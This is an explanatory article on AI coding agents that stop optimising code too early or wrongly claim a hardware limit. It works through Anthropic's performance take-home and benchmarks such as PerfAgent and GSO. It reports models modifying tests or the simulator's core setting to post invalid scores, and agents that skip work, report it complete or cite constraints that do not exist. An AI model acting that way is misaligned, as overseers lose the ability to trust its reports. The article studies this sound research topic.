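# When an AI coding agent says code cannot be made faster: premature stopping and how to check the claim

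## What it means to say that code cannot be made faster

A coding agent is a language model that edits code, runs it and reads the results in a loop, with little or no human help. When people use one to make existing software faster, it has to decide at some point that it has done enough. In its final message, it sometimes claims that the program has reached the limit of the hardware or that the algorithm allows no further improvement. This claim can be right, but it can also be wrong by a wide margin, and the reader usually has no faster program to compare against.

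An agent that says code cannot be made faster may be making either or both of two mistakes. Premature stopping means ending the work while the code could still get faster and the instructions and budget allow more work, whatever reason the agent gives. Asserting a false ceiling means claiming a speed limit that some permitted program can beat. For example, an agent that writes "this is a solid improvement" and quits halfway has stopped prematurely but has not made a false claim about the code.

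### How an agent optimises code

The model runs inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, passes back results and decides when the run ends. The agent or the harness first times the unchanged program, and that time is the baseline. Then the agent changes something, tests whether the program still gives the right answers, and times it again. The agent keeps the change if the program got faster. Otherwise, it reverts the change and tries something else. Speedup is the baseline time divided by the new time, so a program that went from 10 seconds to 4 has a speedup of 2.5×.

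The loop can be simple. Fortune (2026) described a version by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with one file that the agent may edit, one number for it to improve and a fixed time for each experiment. *Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (Merouani, Kara Bernou and Baghdadi, 2025) describes a more elaborate version, COMPILOT, which works on the nested loops of numerical programs. The model receives the code and its baseline running time, 3,030 milliseconds in one example, and proposes a rearrangement, such as splitting the loops into small blocks. A compiler checks that the rearrangement preserves the program's results, then builds and runs the new version. The system reports the measured speedup to the model, which then makes another proposal. In the published examples, one report gives a speedup of 1.83× and another gives 0.88×, which is a slowdown.

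Timing a program shows whether a change made it faster, but not which parts take the most time. The agent needs a profiler for that, a tool that breaks down the running time by part of the program. The profiler helps the agent find the bottleneck, the resource or step that currently limits the program's speed. When a change removes one bottleneck, another resource or step becomes the limit.

### What ends a run

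Most runs end because the model stops requesting tool calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that at each step of a run in OpenAI's Codex, the model either requests a tool call, such as running a command or editing a file, or writes a message to the user, which ends the run. No other condition has to be met. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents the same rule for its own agent and lets the user cap turns or spending. The record of the run shows whether it hit a cap, which is worth checking because a run stopped by a cap is not evidence about whether the code can be made faster.

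Some harnesses add their own rules about stopping. GitHub's *The agent loop* distinguishes between the loop ending and the model explicitly marking the task complete. In unattended mode, if the mark is missing, the harness inserts a message telling the model to continue. The harness in *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) intercepts the agent's stop command, rebuilds the program, tests and profiles it, then returns the results and prompts the agent to continue, for up to five submissions. It keeps the fastest correct version.

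Without such a rule, the model decides when to end a run, and it may stop too early or too late. *Termination Lag* (2026) found that some agents kept working too long when fixing bugs. In 82% of the runs where the model Qwen3-Coder reached a correct fix on one benchmark, its first edit already passed the tests, but it continued working. A test can define when a bug fix is finished, whereas optimisation has no defined end point until somebody calculates one.

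### Four claims that sound alike

COMPILOT's model ends a run with the command "no_further_transformations", which it is instructed to use only when it judges that no promising change remains. The command sounds like a fact about the code, but it reflects only an estimate of what further search would find. Agents' closing messages are ambiguous in the same way, and four different claims can be expressed in nearly the same words.

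**"I have no more ideas"** describes the agent's search, and the evidence for it is a list of what the agent tried. It can be true even when the program has a lot of headroom, the gap between the current running time and the best achievable. What an agent thinks to try depends heavily on the information it has. Deng and colleagues describe a task in NumPy, a Python library for arrays, where the agent had to speed up text replacement. Creating small objects one by one in C code beneath the Python layer took about 80% of the time, and Python's built-in profiler does not show that code. An agent without better information stops at a fix in Python. With a profile that also covered the C code, the agent wrote a new C routine and reached a 5.87× speedup.

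**"This design is at its limit"** is a claim about code in which certain choices stay fixed: the algorithm, the data layout, the language and the set of permitted changes. To support it, the agent has to count the work the design requires and show by measurement that the machine is doing that work about as fast as it can. A different design might still be faster. COMPILOT could combine only nine kinds of loop change, and on Cholesky factorisation, a standard matrix calculation, its typical speedup was about 1×, meaning no improvement, at every input size. Pluto, an established optimiser with a richer set of changes, did better on the same calculation, and Merouani and colleagues attribute the difference to that richer set.

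**"No program on this machine can do the task faster"** also covers programs that nobody has written yet. Supporting this claim requires proving a lower bound, which is a time that no program within stated assumptions can beat. The bound is the minimum amount of work that every permitted program must do, divided by the fastest rate at which the machine could do that work.

**"No algorithm can do it in fewer steps"** is a mathematical claim that doesn't depend on the machine. The evidence for it is a proof that covers every possible method. Such proofs exist for simple tasks. The University of Seville's *Multiplication is easier than you might think* explains that adding two n-digit numbers takes at least 2n steps, because any method has to read all 2n digits, since changing any one of them would change the sum.

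A proof of the minimum number of steps a task requires usually establishes only how that number grows with the size of the input, so a program can match that growth rate and still run ten times slower than necessary. A method with few steps can also be slow in practice if those steps access scattered parts of memory or leave most of the processor idle.

An invented example shows how an agent can go from "I have no more ideas" to "no program can do it faster". A shop has 100,000 customers and 100,000 newsletter subscribers, and a script finds the e-mail addresses that appear on both lists. The script checks each customer's address against the subscriber list one entry at a time, which takes up to ten billion comparisons and 200 seconds. An agent rewrites the loop in C and runs it on eight cores, cutting the time to 1.3 seconds, a speedup of about 150×. It tries a few more tricks, but none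 of them helps, and it runs out of ideas. In its closing message, the agent argues that eight cores, each making a billion comparisons per second, need at least 1.25 seconds to make ten billion comparisons, so the script is at the hardware limit.

Every number in the message is correct, but the ten billion comparisons come from the nested loop, not from the task. The script could instead put the subscribers into a hash table, which finds an entry in about one step regardless of how many it holds. It would then need one insertion per subscriber and one lookup per customer, about 200,000 steps in total, and would finish in a few hundredths of a second in ordinary Python. The agent had good evidence that its own design could not be made faster, but it reported that no program could be faster. An agent can make this mistake without any intent to deceive, and the arithmetic makes its claim look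 far better supported than "I am out of ideas" would.

### Refuting a limit and proving one

The claim that code cannot be made faster covers every permitted program. A single valid program that runs faster refutes it, even if nobody can explain why the claim was wrong. Failed attempts do not prove it, because even after a hundred of them, a program that nobody tried could still be faster.

Multiplication is the classic case. The school method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so two n-digit numbers take about n² steps. At a Moscow seminar in 1960, the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could do essentially better. People had multiplied this way for some 4,000 years, and he thought somebody would have found a better method by then if one existed. Anatoly Karatsuba, who was 23, began working towards a lower bound on the number of steps.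 In less than a week, he found that the algorithm he had meant to use for this was itself a faster way to multiply.

His trick is short enough to give in full. Split each number of 2n digits into an upper and a lower half, A = A₁·10ⁿ + A₀ and B = B₁·10ⁿ + B₀. The product AB needs A₁B₁, A₀B₀ and the sum A₁B₀ + A₀B₁, which looks like four multiplications of half-size numbers. But

A₁B₀ + A₀B₁ = (A₁ − A₀)(B₀ − B₁) + A₁B₁ + A₀B₀,

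and the last two products are already at hand, so three multiplications are enough. Apply the same split to the halves, then to the quarters and so on, and the number of steps grows as n^1.585 instead of n². For numbers of 1,024 digits the school method multiplies 1,048,576 pairs of digits. Karatsuba's multiplies 59,049, at the price of some extra additions.

For most of those four thousand years, hardly anyone was looking for a faster way to multiply. Even Gauss did not consider improving the method, according to the University of Seville page, because it was a good one and people rarely had to multiply very long numbers. Software that experts have tuned for years may also have room for improvement. *Is manual software optimization a thing of the past?* (2026) reports that a general-purpose agent made mature, hand-optimised software several times faster and beat an algorithm that an expert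 had designed.

Failed attempts are some evidence that code cannot be made faster when they are numerous, varied and competent, but many are not. In COMPILOT, about two-thirds of the model's proposals never ran, because they were malformed or broke the dependencies between the program's calculations. Such failures are no evidence of how fast the loop could run. Results also vary between runs. With the same model and menu, taking the best of five fresh starts raised the typical speedup from 2.66× to 3.54×.

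Proving a limit requires an argument that covers every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, and such arguments are hard to find. Mathematicians have improved on Karatsuba's multiplication method several times. According to the University of Seville, it is still an open problem whether every multiplication method needs at least on the order of n log n steps.

### What a bound rests on

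A performance ceiling is the speed that corresponds to a lower bound on running time. If no permitted program can finish in less than 2 milliseconds and the baseline takes 10, no speedup above 5× is possible. The ceiling is real if the assumptions behind the bound hold for every permitted program. There may still be no program that reaches it. The best achievable time might be 2 milliseconds or 3.5, so the gap between the current time and the bound is the maximum possible headroom. If a program already runs at or very near the bound, and the bound is sound, little or no speedup remains. Engineers apply the same idea to kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics processor or other accelerator. A speed-of-light score shows where a kernel's performance falls between a reference implementation and the calculated hardware limit.

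Every bound depends on assumptions about the work, the machine and the rules. The shop's agent made a wrong assumption about the work. Assumptions about the machine usually concern how much of it the calculation includes. COMPILOT ran on a server that can execute 48 threads at once, and one program became 339× faster, mainly because the model spread the program's outer loops across those threads. A limit calculated for a single core would not have applied to that result.

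Whether code can be made faster depends on which programs the rules allow. Any script that compares the shop's two lists from scratch has to read all 200,000 addresses, so that is a sound lower bound. It no longer holds if the script may keep yesterday's answer and look only at new addresses. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume describes writing hiring tests for performance engineers at Anthropic. On one test, Claude Opus 4.5 had stopped at a memory limit that clever tricks could get round. On a later one, about transposing data efficiently (swapping its rows and columns), the same model transposed the whole computation instead, an optimisation that had not occurred to Hume. It would not have worked in the real case behind the test, so he changed the problem to exclude it. The two versions of the problem allow different programs, so a lower bound for one may not hold for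 the other.

Someone checking a claim that code cannot be made faster can start with the steps that take the least effort. The first is to calculate the least time the task could take, whatever program is used, and to write down the assumptions behind that figure. If the current program already runs close to that time and the assumptions hold, the claim stands and the work can end. If a gap remains, the next step is to measure where the extra time goes and use those measurements to guide a search for a faster program. A faster program refutes the claim only if it gives correct answers, was timed properly and breaks no rules, so the last step is to confirm all three.

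## A worked case: the agent that stopped at a memory limit

In one reported session at Anthropic, an agent stopped at what it wrongly took to be a hardware limit. The code it was working on is now public, so anyone can redo the arithmetic and see how such a mistake could arise.

### The test and the session

Since early 2024, applicants for performance engineering jobs at Anthropic have taken a test that Hume designed. They speed up a program for an accelerator simulated in Python, and their score is the number of clock cycles the program takes. Over 1,000 people have completed it. Hume made the problem deep enough that even strong candidates would not finish everything. In 2025 Claude Opus 4 beat almost all applicants within the four hours allowed, so he wrote a second version with a two-hour limit and better starting code. That version starts at 18,532 cycles, according to the notes to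 the published code (Anthropic, 2026).

Hume then tried a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 on the two-hour test and watched it work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It removed the initial bottlenecks, applied the common small optimisations and passed the hiring threshold in under an hour. Then it stopped because it had concluded that memory bandwidth, the rate at which the machine can read data from memory, was an insurmountable limit. "Most humans reach the same conclusion," Hume writes, but some tricks get round the limit by exploiting the structure of the problem.

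He told the agent what cycle count was achievable. It thought for a while and found the trick, then debugged its program and added further optimisations. At the end of the two hours, its score matched the best human score for that time, which was set by someone who had relied heavily on Claude 4.

Hume also ran the models in an internal harness that gives them far more computing time. Anthropic published these results, all for the version that starts at 18,532 cycles:

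| Cycles | Model | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 2,164 | Claude Opus 4 | Many hours in the harness |
| 1,790 | Claude Opus 4.5 | A casual Claude Code session, about equal to the best human result in two hours |
| 1,579 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Two hours in the harness |
| 1,548 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Many more than two hours in the harness |
| 1,487 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours in the harness |
| 1,363 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Many hours in an improved harness |

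The 1,790 entry fits the session in which Hume gave the hint, though he does not say it is the same one. Even 1,363 cycles was not the limit. Anthropic says the best human result without a time limit is substantially lower, but does not disclose the figure.

### How the limit could come out at 2,048 cycles

Hume does not report what the agent calculated or at what cycle count it stopped. The calculation below is a reconstruction from the published code, and the agent may have reasoned differently.

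The program moves 256 items down a binary tree, in which every node above the bottom level has two children. Each item carries a number and starts at the root, the top node. In each round, the program combines the item's number with the number stored at its current node and runs the result through a hash function, which scrambles it. If the output is even, the item moves to the left child, and if it is odd, to the right. An item that moves past the bottom level returns to the root. The code reproduced on Mintlify, a documentation site, runs 16 rounds on a tree of height 10, which has 2,047 nodes.

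According to Mintlify, the machine can do up to twelve arithmetic operations on single numbers, six on groups of eight numbers, two loads, two stores and one "flow" operation, such as a jump or a choice between two values, in a single cycle. A load copies data from main memory into scratch memory, a small working store that holds 1,536 numbers. Arithmetic works only on numbers in scratch memory.

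The straightforward program loads one node for each item in each round:

256 items × 16 rounds = 4,096 loads

4,096 loads ÷ 2 loads per cycle = 2,048 cycles

One kind of load fetches eight numbers at once, but only from neighbouring addresses, and the items soon scatter across the tree. The program also cannot fetch a node early, because the hash in one round determines which node the item visits in the next. The calculated figure of 2,048 cycles is close to a measured result. *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* (2026), an account by an engineer who took up the public challenge, reports 2,107 cycles for a well-packed program that makes all 4,096 loads. The extra 59 cycles went mostly on loading constants and storing the results. An agent with a program like that would see that the load unit was busy nearly all the time and that the calculation was within 3% of the measured time.

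Several people who attempted the public version reached the same conclusion, which supports Hume's remark about humans. In *Taking on Anthropic's Public Performance Engineering Interview Challenge*, Tejo did the same calculation and called 2,048 cycles the "low bound". *Optimizing Anthropic's VLIW SIMD Assignment* (2026) refers to a "2,000 cycle barrier" and describes the task as fundamentally limited by loads. Both attempts later got well below 2,000 cycles.

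### Getting below it

The task does not require the 4,096 loads that the straightforward program makes. The input consists of 2,047 node values and 256 starting values, 2,303 numbers in all. The machine can make two eight-number loads per cycle, so it could read the entire input in 144 cycles. The hard part is getting the right node value to each item. The tree does not fit into scratch memory, and the machine has no instruction for reading scratch memory at an address the program has calculated, so the straightforward program goes back to main memory for every look-up.

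Near the top of the tree, it doesn't have to. In the first round all 256 items are at the root, so one load serves all of them. In the second round they are spread over two nodes, in the third over four and in the fourth over eight. A program can load these few values once, keep them in scratch memory and pick the right one for each item by arithmetic. Suppose the two nodes below the root hold the values p and q, and b is 0 for an item that went left and 1 for an item that went right. The value the item needs is

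p + b × (q − p),

which equals p when b is 0 and q when b is 1. The program works out q − p once. After that, a single multiply-and-add instruction makes the selection for eight items at a time, replacing eight separate loads. *Optimizing a Kernel from 147,734 to 2,333 Cycles* (2026), by a newcomer to this kind of work, shows the method in code.

With four nodes, the program makes three selections: one within the left pair, one within the right pair and one between the two results. A level with n nodes takes n − 1 selections for each group of eight items, so the number of selections roughly doubles with each level down. Each level saves the same number of loads, so the trick is worthwhile only near the top.

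All items move down one level per round, so they reach the bottom level together in round 11 and return to the root in round 12. Counting the root as level 0, they visit levels 0 to 4 twice and levels 5 to 10 once over the 16 rounds. Each of the top five levels therefore accounts for 512 of the 4,096 loads. The table shows how many loads remain as a program replaces more of them with selections. It omits a few dozen loads for starting values, constants and the top nodes.

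| Levels handled by selection | Loads left | Cycles needed for those loads | Selections, each for eight items |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 2,048 | 0 |
| 0 | 3,584 | 1,792 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 3,072 | 1,536 | 64 |
| 0 to 2 | 2,560 | 1,280 | 256 |
| 0 to 3 | 2,048 | 1,024 | 704 |
| 0 to 4 | 1,536 | 768 | 1,664 |

Five of Anthropic's six published scores are below 2,048 cycles, the minimum needed to load a node for every item in every round, so the programs behind them must have skipped some of those loads. In 1,363 cycles, the machine can make at most 2,726 loads, 1,370 fewer than the straightforward program needs. Claude Opus 4's score of 2,164 is above 2,048, but its program may also have skipped some loads. The newcomer's program selected values at levels 0 to 2 and still took 2,333 cycles, because other parts of it were slower.

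The rules permit all of this. According to Mintlify's summary, a contestant may change the instructions, the pattern of memory access and the algorithm, but not the tests, the tree or the number of items and rounds. Anthropic warns that none of the entries below 1,300 cycles on the first day after release was valid, because in each case a language model had modified the tests. In one of its examples, a model "fixes" the simulator's single-core setting so that it can use several cores. The 2,048-cycle calculation assumes a single core, so a program that uses several does not refute it.

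### The limit after that

As a program makes fewer loads, other work starts to limit its speed. The engineer who measured 2,107 cycles added selection one level at a time. Handling level 0 brought the count to 1,860, level 1 to 1,722 and level 2 to 1,655. Each step cut the time needed for loads by 256 cycles, but the total running time fell by 247, then 138, then 67. Part of the reason was uneven scheduling, which left the load unit idle at times. Arithmetic was also becoming the bottleneck.

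The same account estimates the total arithmetic at 65,536 operations. Each item needs 16 operations per round: one to combine the two numbers, twelve for the hash and three to find the next node. The six vector units handle 48 numbers per cycle and the twelve scalar units another 12, so the arithmetic takes about 1,092 cycles with every unit busy. The engineer's program had been using only the vector units, which would need at least 1,365 cycles for the same work. Moving some of the work to the scalar units cut the measured time from 1,498 to 1,240 cycles, and a last adjustment brought it to 1,218.

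When selection handles levels 0 to 3, loads need 1,024 cycles and arithmetic about 1,092. The flow unit can make one selection per cycle, so the 704 selections fit. Handling level 4 the same way would free up the load unit, but the flow unit could not make the resulting 1,664 selections in the time, and some would have to move to the arithmetic units, which are already full. *Anthropics Compiler Challenge*, another engineer's analysis, describes the remaining problem as balancing these units in every cycle. It derives the same 2,048-cycle figure for the loads and states that a program can finish in under 1,000. It gets there by replacing more than 280 of the 512 eight-item look-ups, which covers all of levels 0 to 3 and a little of level 4. The remaining look-ups need at most 928 cycles of loads.

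A time under 1,000 cycles also beats the arithmetic estimate of 1,092. The engineer who made that estimate said that it held only for a program that computes exactly as described, and at 1,218 cycles expected quickly diminishing returns. But the number of operations can come down too. The third stage of the hash turns a number a into b = 33a + c, where c is a constant. The fourth takes b + d, with another constant d, and combines it with 512b by XOR, a bit-by-bit comparison. Done in sequence, the two stages take four operations. Substituting the first formula into the second gives

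(33a + (c + d)) XOR (16,896a + 512c),

which takes only three, because the program can calculate c + d and 512c in advance. The program can also skip finding the next node at the bottom level, where every item returns to the root, and in the last round, where every item stops. In the two rounds at the root, one operation is enough to record whether an item went left or right. These changes leave 58,880 operations, or about 981 cycles, before any selections that spill over into the arithmetic units. There may be more to save, so 981 is not a proven minimum either.

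At least one later model has come close to that figure. *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*, which explains a public leaderboard run by the investment firm Paradigm, lists 999 cycles for Claude Fable 5 in a single four-hour run and 1,378 for Claude Opus 4.8 in a single three-hour run. Paradigm takes the worst score over nine random inputs and rejects programs that exploit the test software. It cautions that others may not be able to reproduce these single runs. Several people had published their solutions by mid-2026, so the newer models may have learned the trick from those.

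### What the hint gave away

The session is good evidence that an agent can stop at a supposed limit when a large gain is still available. It doesn't show how often that happens, because it is one run of a pre-release model. Hume, who watched the run, described it in a few sentences and published no transcript, so nobody else can check what the agent measured or how firmly it stated the limit.

It is also unclear why the agent started making progress again, because the hint revealed both that a better program existed and how much better it was. If the agent had calculated 2,048 cycles, a target well below that would have shown that one of its assumptions was wrong. The size of the difference would also have shown that small adjustments could not be enough, which suggests looking at the number of loads. An instruction to keep trying contains neither fact. Hume reports no comparison run in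 which he gave only such an instruction, or said that a better program existed without giving the number. The harness runs reached lower counts with more time, but he does not say whether the harness supplied a target.

People trying to speed up ordinary software can rarely give this kind of hint, because nobody has written the faster program yet. A calculated lower bound is a weaker substitute, because it may be impossible to reach.

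Tejo's attempt suggests that knowing a better score exists may not be enough. He got his program to about 2,700 cycles, then gave it to Claude Code with a loose instruction to work out how to improve it, and the agent got stuck. Anthropic's list of scores was in the notes that came with the code, though Tejo does not say whether the agent had read them. Memory was not yet the obstacle, because 2,700 cycles leave ample time for 4,096 loads. The agent made progress when Tejo told it to build a better way of overlapping the work on different items and a scheduler that tracked which instructions depended on which. That brought the program to 1,514 cycles. Tejo then corrected the batch size, a one-line change, and reached 1,474.

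Hume made the reverse mistake himself with the data-transposition problem, which he had meant as a replacement test. He took Claude Opus 4.5's failure at one thinking budget as a sign of what it could do at any budget. The hard part of the problem was avoiding bank conflicts. Fast memory is often divided into separate banks, and requests that hit the same bank at the same moment have to wait for each other. After Hume blocked the option of transposing the whole computation, the model made some progress but could not find the most efficient solution, so he thought he had his new test. He still had doubts and ran the model again with a longer thinking budget, using a Claude Code feature called "ultrathink", and it solved the problem, including the bank conflicts. In hindsight, he thought the problem was a poor choice because engineers on many platforms have struggled with it and the model had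 plenty of training data.

His next design used puzzles with a tiny, unusual instruction set, and Claude Opus 4.5 failed the first one he tried. This time he wrote more puzzles and had colleagues check that people who knew the puzzles less well than he did could still beat the model.

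## How often agents stop too soon

To measure how often agents stop too soon, as one did in the session at Anthropic, researchers need many runs on code for which a faster version already exists, because that version proves that more improvement was possible. False claims that code cannot be made faster are harder to count, because somebody also has to read each agent's closing message and check whether it was true. Most studies record the final program and its running time but not the closing message, so the evidence that agents stop early is much stronger than the evidence that they make false claims.

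### Sending the agent back to work

The most informative experiment tested PerfAgent, the harness from Deng and colleagues that intercepts the agent's stop command. In July 2026 they reported results on two benchmarks in which agents try to match speedups that human experts had achieved in popular Python packages. GSO has 102 tasks from ten packages, including NumPy and pandas. SWE-fficiency-Lite is a random sample of 100 tasks from a larger set and covers nine packages. In each task, the agent gets the package's code and a script that uses one of its functions, and has to make the script run faster without changing what the package does.

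GSO is harder than SWE-fficiency-Lite. Half of its expert solutions change at least 140 lines, compared with 20 for SWE-fficiency-Lite, and 59% use lower-level languages such as C or Rust, compared with 12%. GSO also times the agent's program on hidden inputs, whereas SWE-fficiency-Lite times only the script the agent has seen.

A solution matches the expert if it passes the correctness tests and reaches at least 95% of the expert's speedup. Deng and colleagues exclude solutions that a detector flags as cheating. OpenHands, a general-purpose harness, matched the expert on 19.6% of GSO tasks and 26% of SWE-fficiency-Lite tasks with GPT-5.1. PerfAgent, with the same model, reached 39.2% and 74%.

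Few of the OpenHands failures on GSO came from broken code. Its solutions were correct in 88.2% of tasks, but they reached a speedup of 1.2× or more in only 46.1%. So in at least 42% of tasks, the agent submitted working code that was hardly faster on the hidden inputs, although an expert had already shown that a faster version was possible.

PerfAgent gives the agent information as well as more time. A separate call to a language model briefly summarizes each profile, and the agent gets the first summary before it starts. If a submission fails to build or breaks a test, the controller (the part of the harness that checks submissions) returns only the error output. Deng and colleagues say that telling an agent to keep going is not enough, because without a concrete target it tends to stop again after a marginal change.

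In the NumPy text-replacement task, the agent's first submission was 1.40× faster than the original and its second was 2.36× faster. In the third, the agent wrote its C routine, which raised the speedup to 5.56×. The next profile showed that the code was measuring string lengths repeatedly, and the fourth submission removed this and reached 5.87×. The fifth was slightly slower, at 5.85×, so the controller kept the fourth. An agent that stopped after the first submission would have missed a further speedup of roughly fourfold.

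Deng and colleagues also ran reduced versions of the harness to find out which part of it mattered. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which each version matched the expert, after subtracting for cheating.

| Version, all with GPT-5.1 | GSO | SWE-fficiency-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 19.6 | 26 |
| Codex | 17.7 | 39 |
| Five submissions, timing only | 29.4 | 46 |
| Five submissions, timing and tests | 20.6 | 46 |
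| Five submissions, timing and profiles | 34.4 | 57 |
| PerfAgent (timing, tests and profiles) | 39.2 | 74 |

The timing-only version comes closest to isolating the effect of early stopping, because the controller gives the agent only the speed of its last attempt. It accounts for about half of PerfAgent's advantage over OpenHands on GSO and somewhat less than half on SWE-fficiency-Lite. These figures still don't fully isolate early stopping, because OpenHands differs from PerfAgent's underlying harness in other ways.

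More turns helped most on tasks where the agent could already see the problem. On the 42 GSO tasks that the expert had solved purely in Python, OpenHands matched the expert on 31%, the timing-only version on 45% and PerfAgent on 50%. On the other 60, the figures were 12%, 18% and 32%. More turns closed most of the gap between OpenHands and PerfAgent on the Python tasks, but on the others the agent also needed to find out where the program was spending its time.

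Deng and colleagues also tested whether making five attempts instead of one could explain PerfAgent's lead. They ran OpenHands five times on each task and picked the best result with the benchmark's hidden tests, which nobody could do in practice. On GSO, the best of five runs matched the expert on only 26.5% of tasks, at $11.01 per task against $2.88 for PerfAgent. On SWE-fficiency-Lite, which is easier, it matched the expert on 68%, not far below PerfAgent's 74%. So on SWE-fficiency-Lite, much of a single run's shortfall was bad luck, and a fresh start would often have got further before stopping. On GSO, fresh starts mostly stopped short as well.

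These results are evidence that agents stop early, but not that they wrongly claim the code cannot be made faster, because Deng and colleagues compare the programs and do not examine whether the agent described its first solution as the best possible. Their results come from single runs, and the effect was smaller with Kimi-K2, an open model. PerfAgent raised the share of tasks on which Kimi-K2 matched the expert from 22% to 32% on SWE-fficiency-Lite, but added only about two matches on GSO. PerfAgent with GPT-5.1 also fell short of the expert on 62 of the 102 GSO tasks, so even its last submission could often have been made faster.

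### How much of the gain is repair

Deng and colleagues also tracked the average speedup at each submission. On GSO it rose from 2.5× at the first to 6.4× at the fifth. They present this rise as speed gained after the point where the agent would have stopped. But over the same five submissions, the number of tasks with a failed build or test fell from 53 to 5, so part of the rise came from repairing broken programs rather than speeding up working ones.

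Repairs can move this average a long way because it is a harmonic mean: the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/speedup over all of them. Low values dominate it. Suppose that an agent has two tasks. One program runs 10× faster, and the other is broken and counts as 1×:

2 ÷ (1/10 + 1/1) ≈ 1.8

The agent then repairs the second program, which turns out to be 5× faster than the original:

2 ÷ (1/10 + 1/5) ≈ 6.7

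The average has more than tripled, although the agent has not made any working program faster. It is unclear how failed submissions were counted in the real average. The 53 failures cannot all have counted as 1×, because the average over 102 tasks would then be at most 102 ÷ 53, or about 1.9×.

The average was also measured on the script the agent could see. Deng and colleagues reviewed the seven GSO tasks on which OpenHands matched the expert and PerfAgent did not. In three of them, PerfAgent's solution was fast on the visible script but less fast on the hidden inputs.

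Other results suggest that repair does not explain most of PerfAgent's lead. Adding test results to the timing-only version raised the share of correct solutions from 91% to 96% on GSO and from 80% to 93% on SWE-fficiency-Lite, but the share that matched the expert fell on GSO and did not change on SWE-fficiency-Lite. PerfAgent's final solutions were correct on eight more GSO tasks than those of OpenHands, but matched the expert on 20 more. Comparing final solutions is a better measure of how much speedup agents miss than the rise from 2.5× to 6.4×, which is a poor one. The average for only those tasks whose first submission passed every test would settle the question, but Deng and colleagues do not report it.

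On SWE-fficiency-Lite, many runs ended because they reached their spending limit. With a limit of $5 per task, 89 of the 100 tasks had a first submission, 40 had a third and only 6 had a fifth. Doubling the limit raised these numbers to 98, 67 and 12, and the average speedup at the last turn from 2.7× to 4.0×. A run that hits its spending limit also leaves room for further speedup, but the agent did not choose to stop.

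### Headroom on other benchmarks

Other benchmarks also find that agents often leave large gains behind, though they provide less evidence about why. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) tested agents on distributed systems, which run across several cooperating programs or machines. The researchers had deliberately slowed these systems down, so they knew how much speed could be regained. Over 65 tasks and nine combinations of model and harness, agents regained all of it in 16.7% of attempts, part of it in 27.4%, and produced no valid improvement in the rest. The study suggests that agents with partial gains often fixed a minor inefficiency and missed the main bottleneck.

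*Multi-step SWE* (2026), which has agents build on their own code over many steps, includes 18 optimisation tasks. Agents' programs were correct in 94.3% of the 4,068 recorded steps, with a median speedup of 3.71×. Full credit requires beating a threshold set by a reference solution. Of the steps that missed full credit, 88.2% produced correct code that was too slow. The agents in both studies may have believed they had finished, run out of ideas, or reached a limit on time or cost.

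Separating these cases requires a record of how each run ended. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) recorded this for a different kind of task, in which agents had to turn their own abilities into a program that uses few resources. Of 60 runs, 21 used up their budget and 39 ended because the agent marked the task complete. Some of those 39 delivered poor solutions with budget left, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often marked the task complete early. When the researchers stopped enforcing the budget, some agents improved substantially, but overall the programs still performed worse than the underlying models could when used directly.

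Comparing an agent's code with a human expert's can understate how much faster the code could be. *KernelShift* (2026) compares kernels with a calculated hardware limit as well as with experts' code. On tasks from ncnn and llama.cpp, two libraries for running neural networks, the experts' kernels reach only 7–8% of the limit. The leading agents reach two to three times that, roughly 14–24%. An agent that stopped there could truthfully report that it had beaten the expert, even though its code was still at least four times slower than the limit. That limit may not be achievable in practice. On a third set of tasks, from Arm's KleidiAI library, the experts reached 43% of the limit and beat every agent.

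### The reasons agents give

Direct reports of agents wrongly calling something impossible are rare. One comes from *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026 by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It describes one researcher's experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large and difficult tasks. When a result is difficult but probably achievable, the researcher writes, "AIs will often assert impossibility or fundamental blockers that aren't clearly there." The researcher adds that the obstacle is sometimes real.

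The post gives no count or example for that sentence, which isn't specifically about speed. It covers agents that stop early and claim to have finished in much more detail. Opus 4.5 regularly skipped parts of large, loosely specified tasks and then reported the tasks as complete. In one case, when the researcher asked it to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous work, it wrote new versions of most of the functions but did not make the program use them. Its report described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When a second AI reviewing its work pointed out missing parts, the agent sometimes cited time constraints that did not exist. When asked directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not.

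The Redwood Research researcher says that these problems are worst on work that is hard to check, and that they probably appear much less in ordinary programming under close supervision. In optimisation, running time is easy to measure, so an agent has little room to exaggerate a speedup to someone who measures it. It is much harder to check a claim that no faster program exists, so an agent that makes this claim wrongly may never be corrected.

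Press reports give similar accounts of unfinished work. Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, describes a user who asked Claude Code to go through 80 files. The agent said it had gone through all of them, but it had opened only 11. Nolan also reports that Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip maker AMD, audited nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions and concluded that the tool had become "lazy". Anthropic attributed that episode to several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise. These agents claimed to have done more than they had, but no agent in these reports claimed that the rest could not be done.

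An agent can say a task is complete when it still has something to try. In *CompressionBench* (2026), agents had to make language models smaller while losing as little quality as possible, and to keep working until a time limit. In 17 of the 36 runs, the agent declared the task complete and later changed the model's weights without a human prompting it to continue.

Unlike the other sources, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.7* seems at first to show several agents giving up on a task where a faster program is known to exist. It was published in May 2026 to announce Qwen3.7-Max, and compares that model with four others on the same task. Each model had to speed up a kernel for attention, a central calculation in language models, on an accelerator from T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit. Qwen3.7-Max had no documentation for the chip and worked for about 35 hours, testing 432 versions of the kernel. Its best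 version was 10.0× faster than the reference, and it was still finding improvements after more than 30 hours. GLM 5.1 reached 7.3×, Kimi K2.6 5.0×, DeepSeek V4 Pro 3.3× and the older Qwen3.6-Plus 1.1×.

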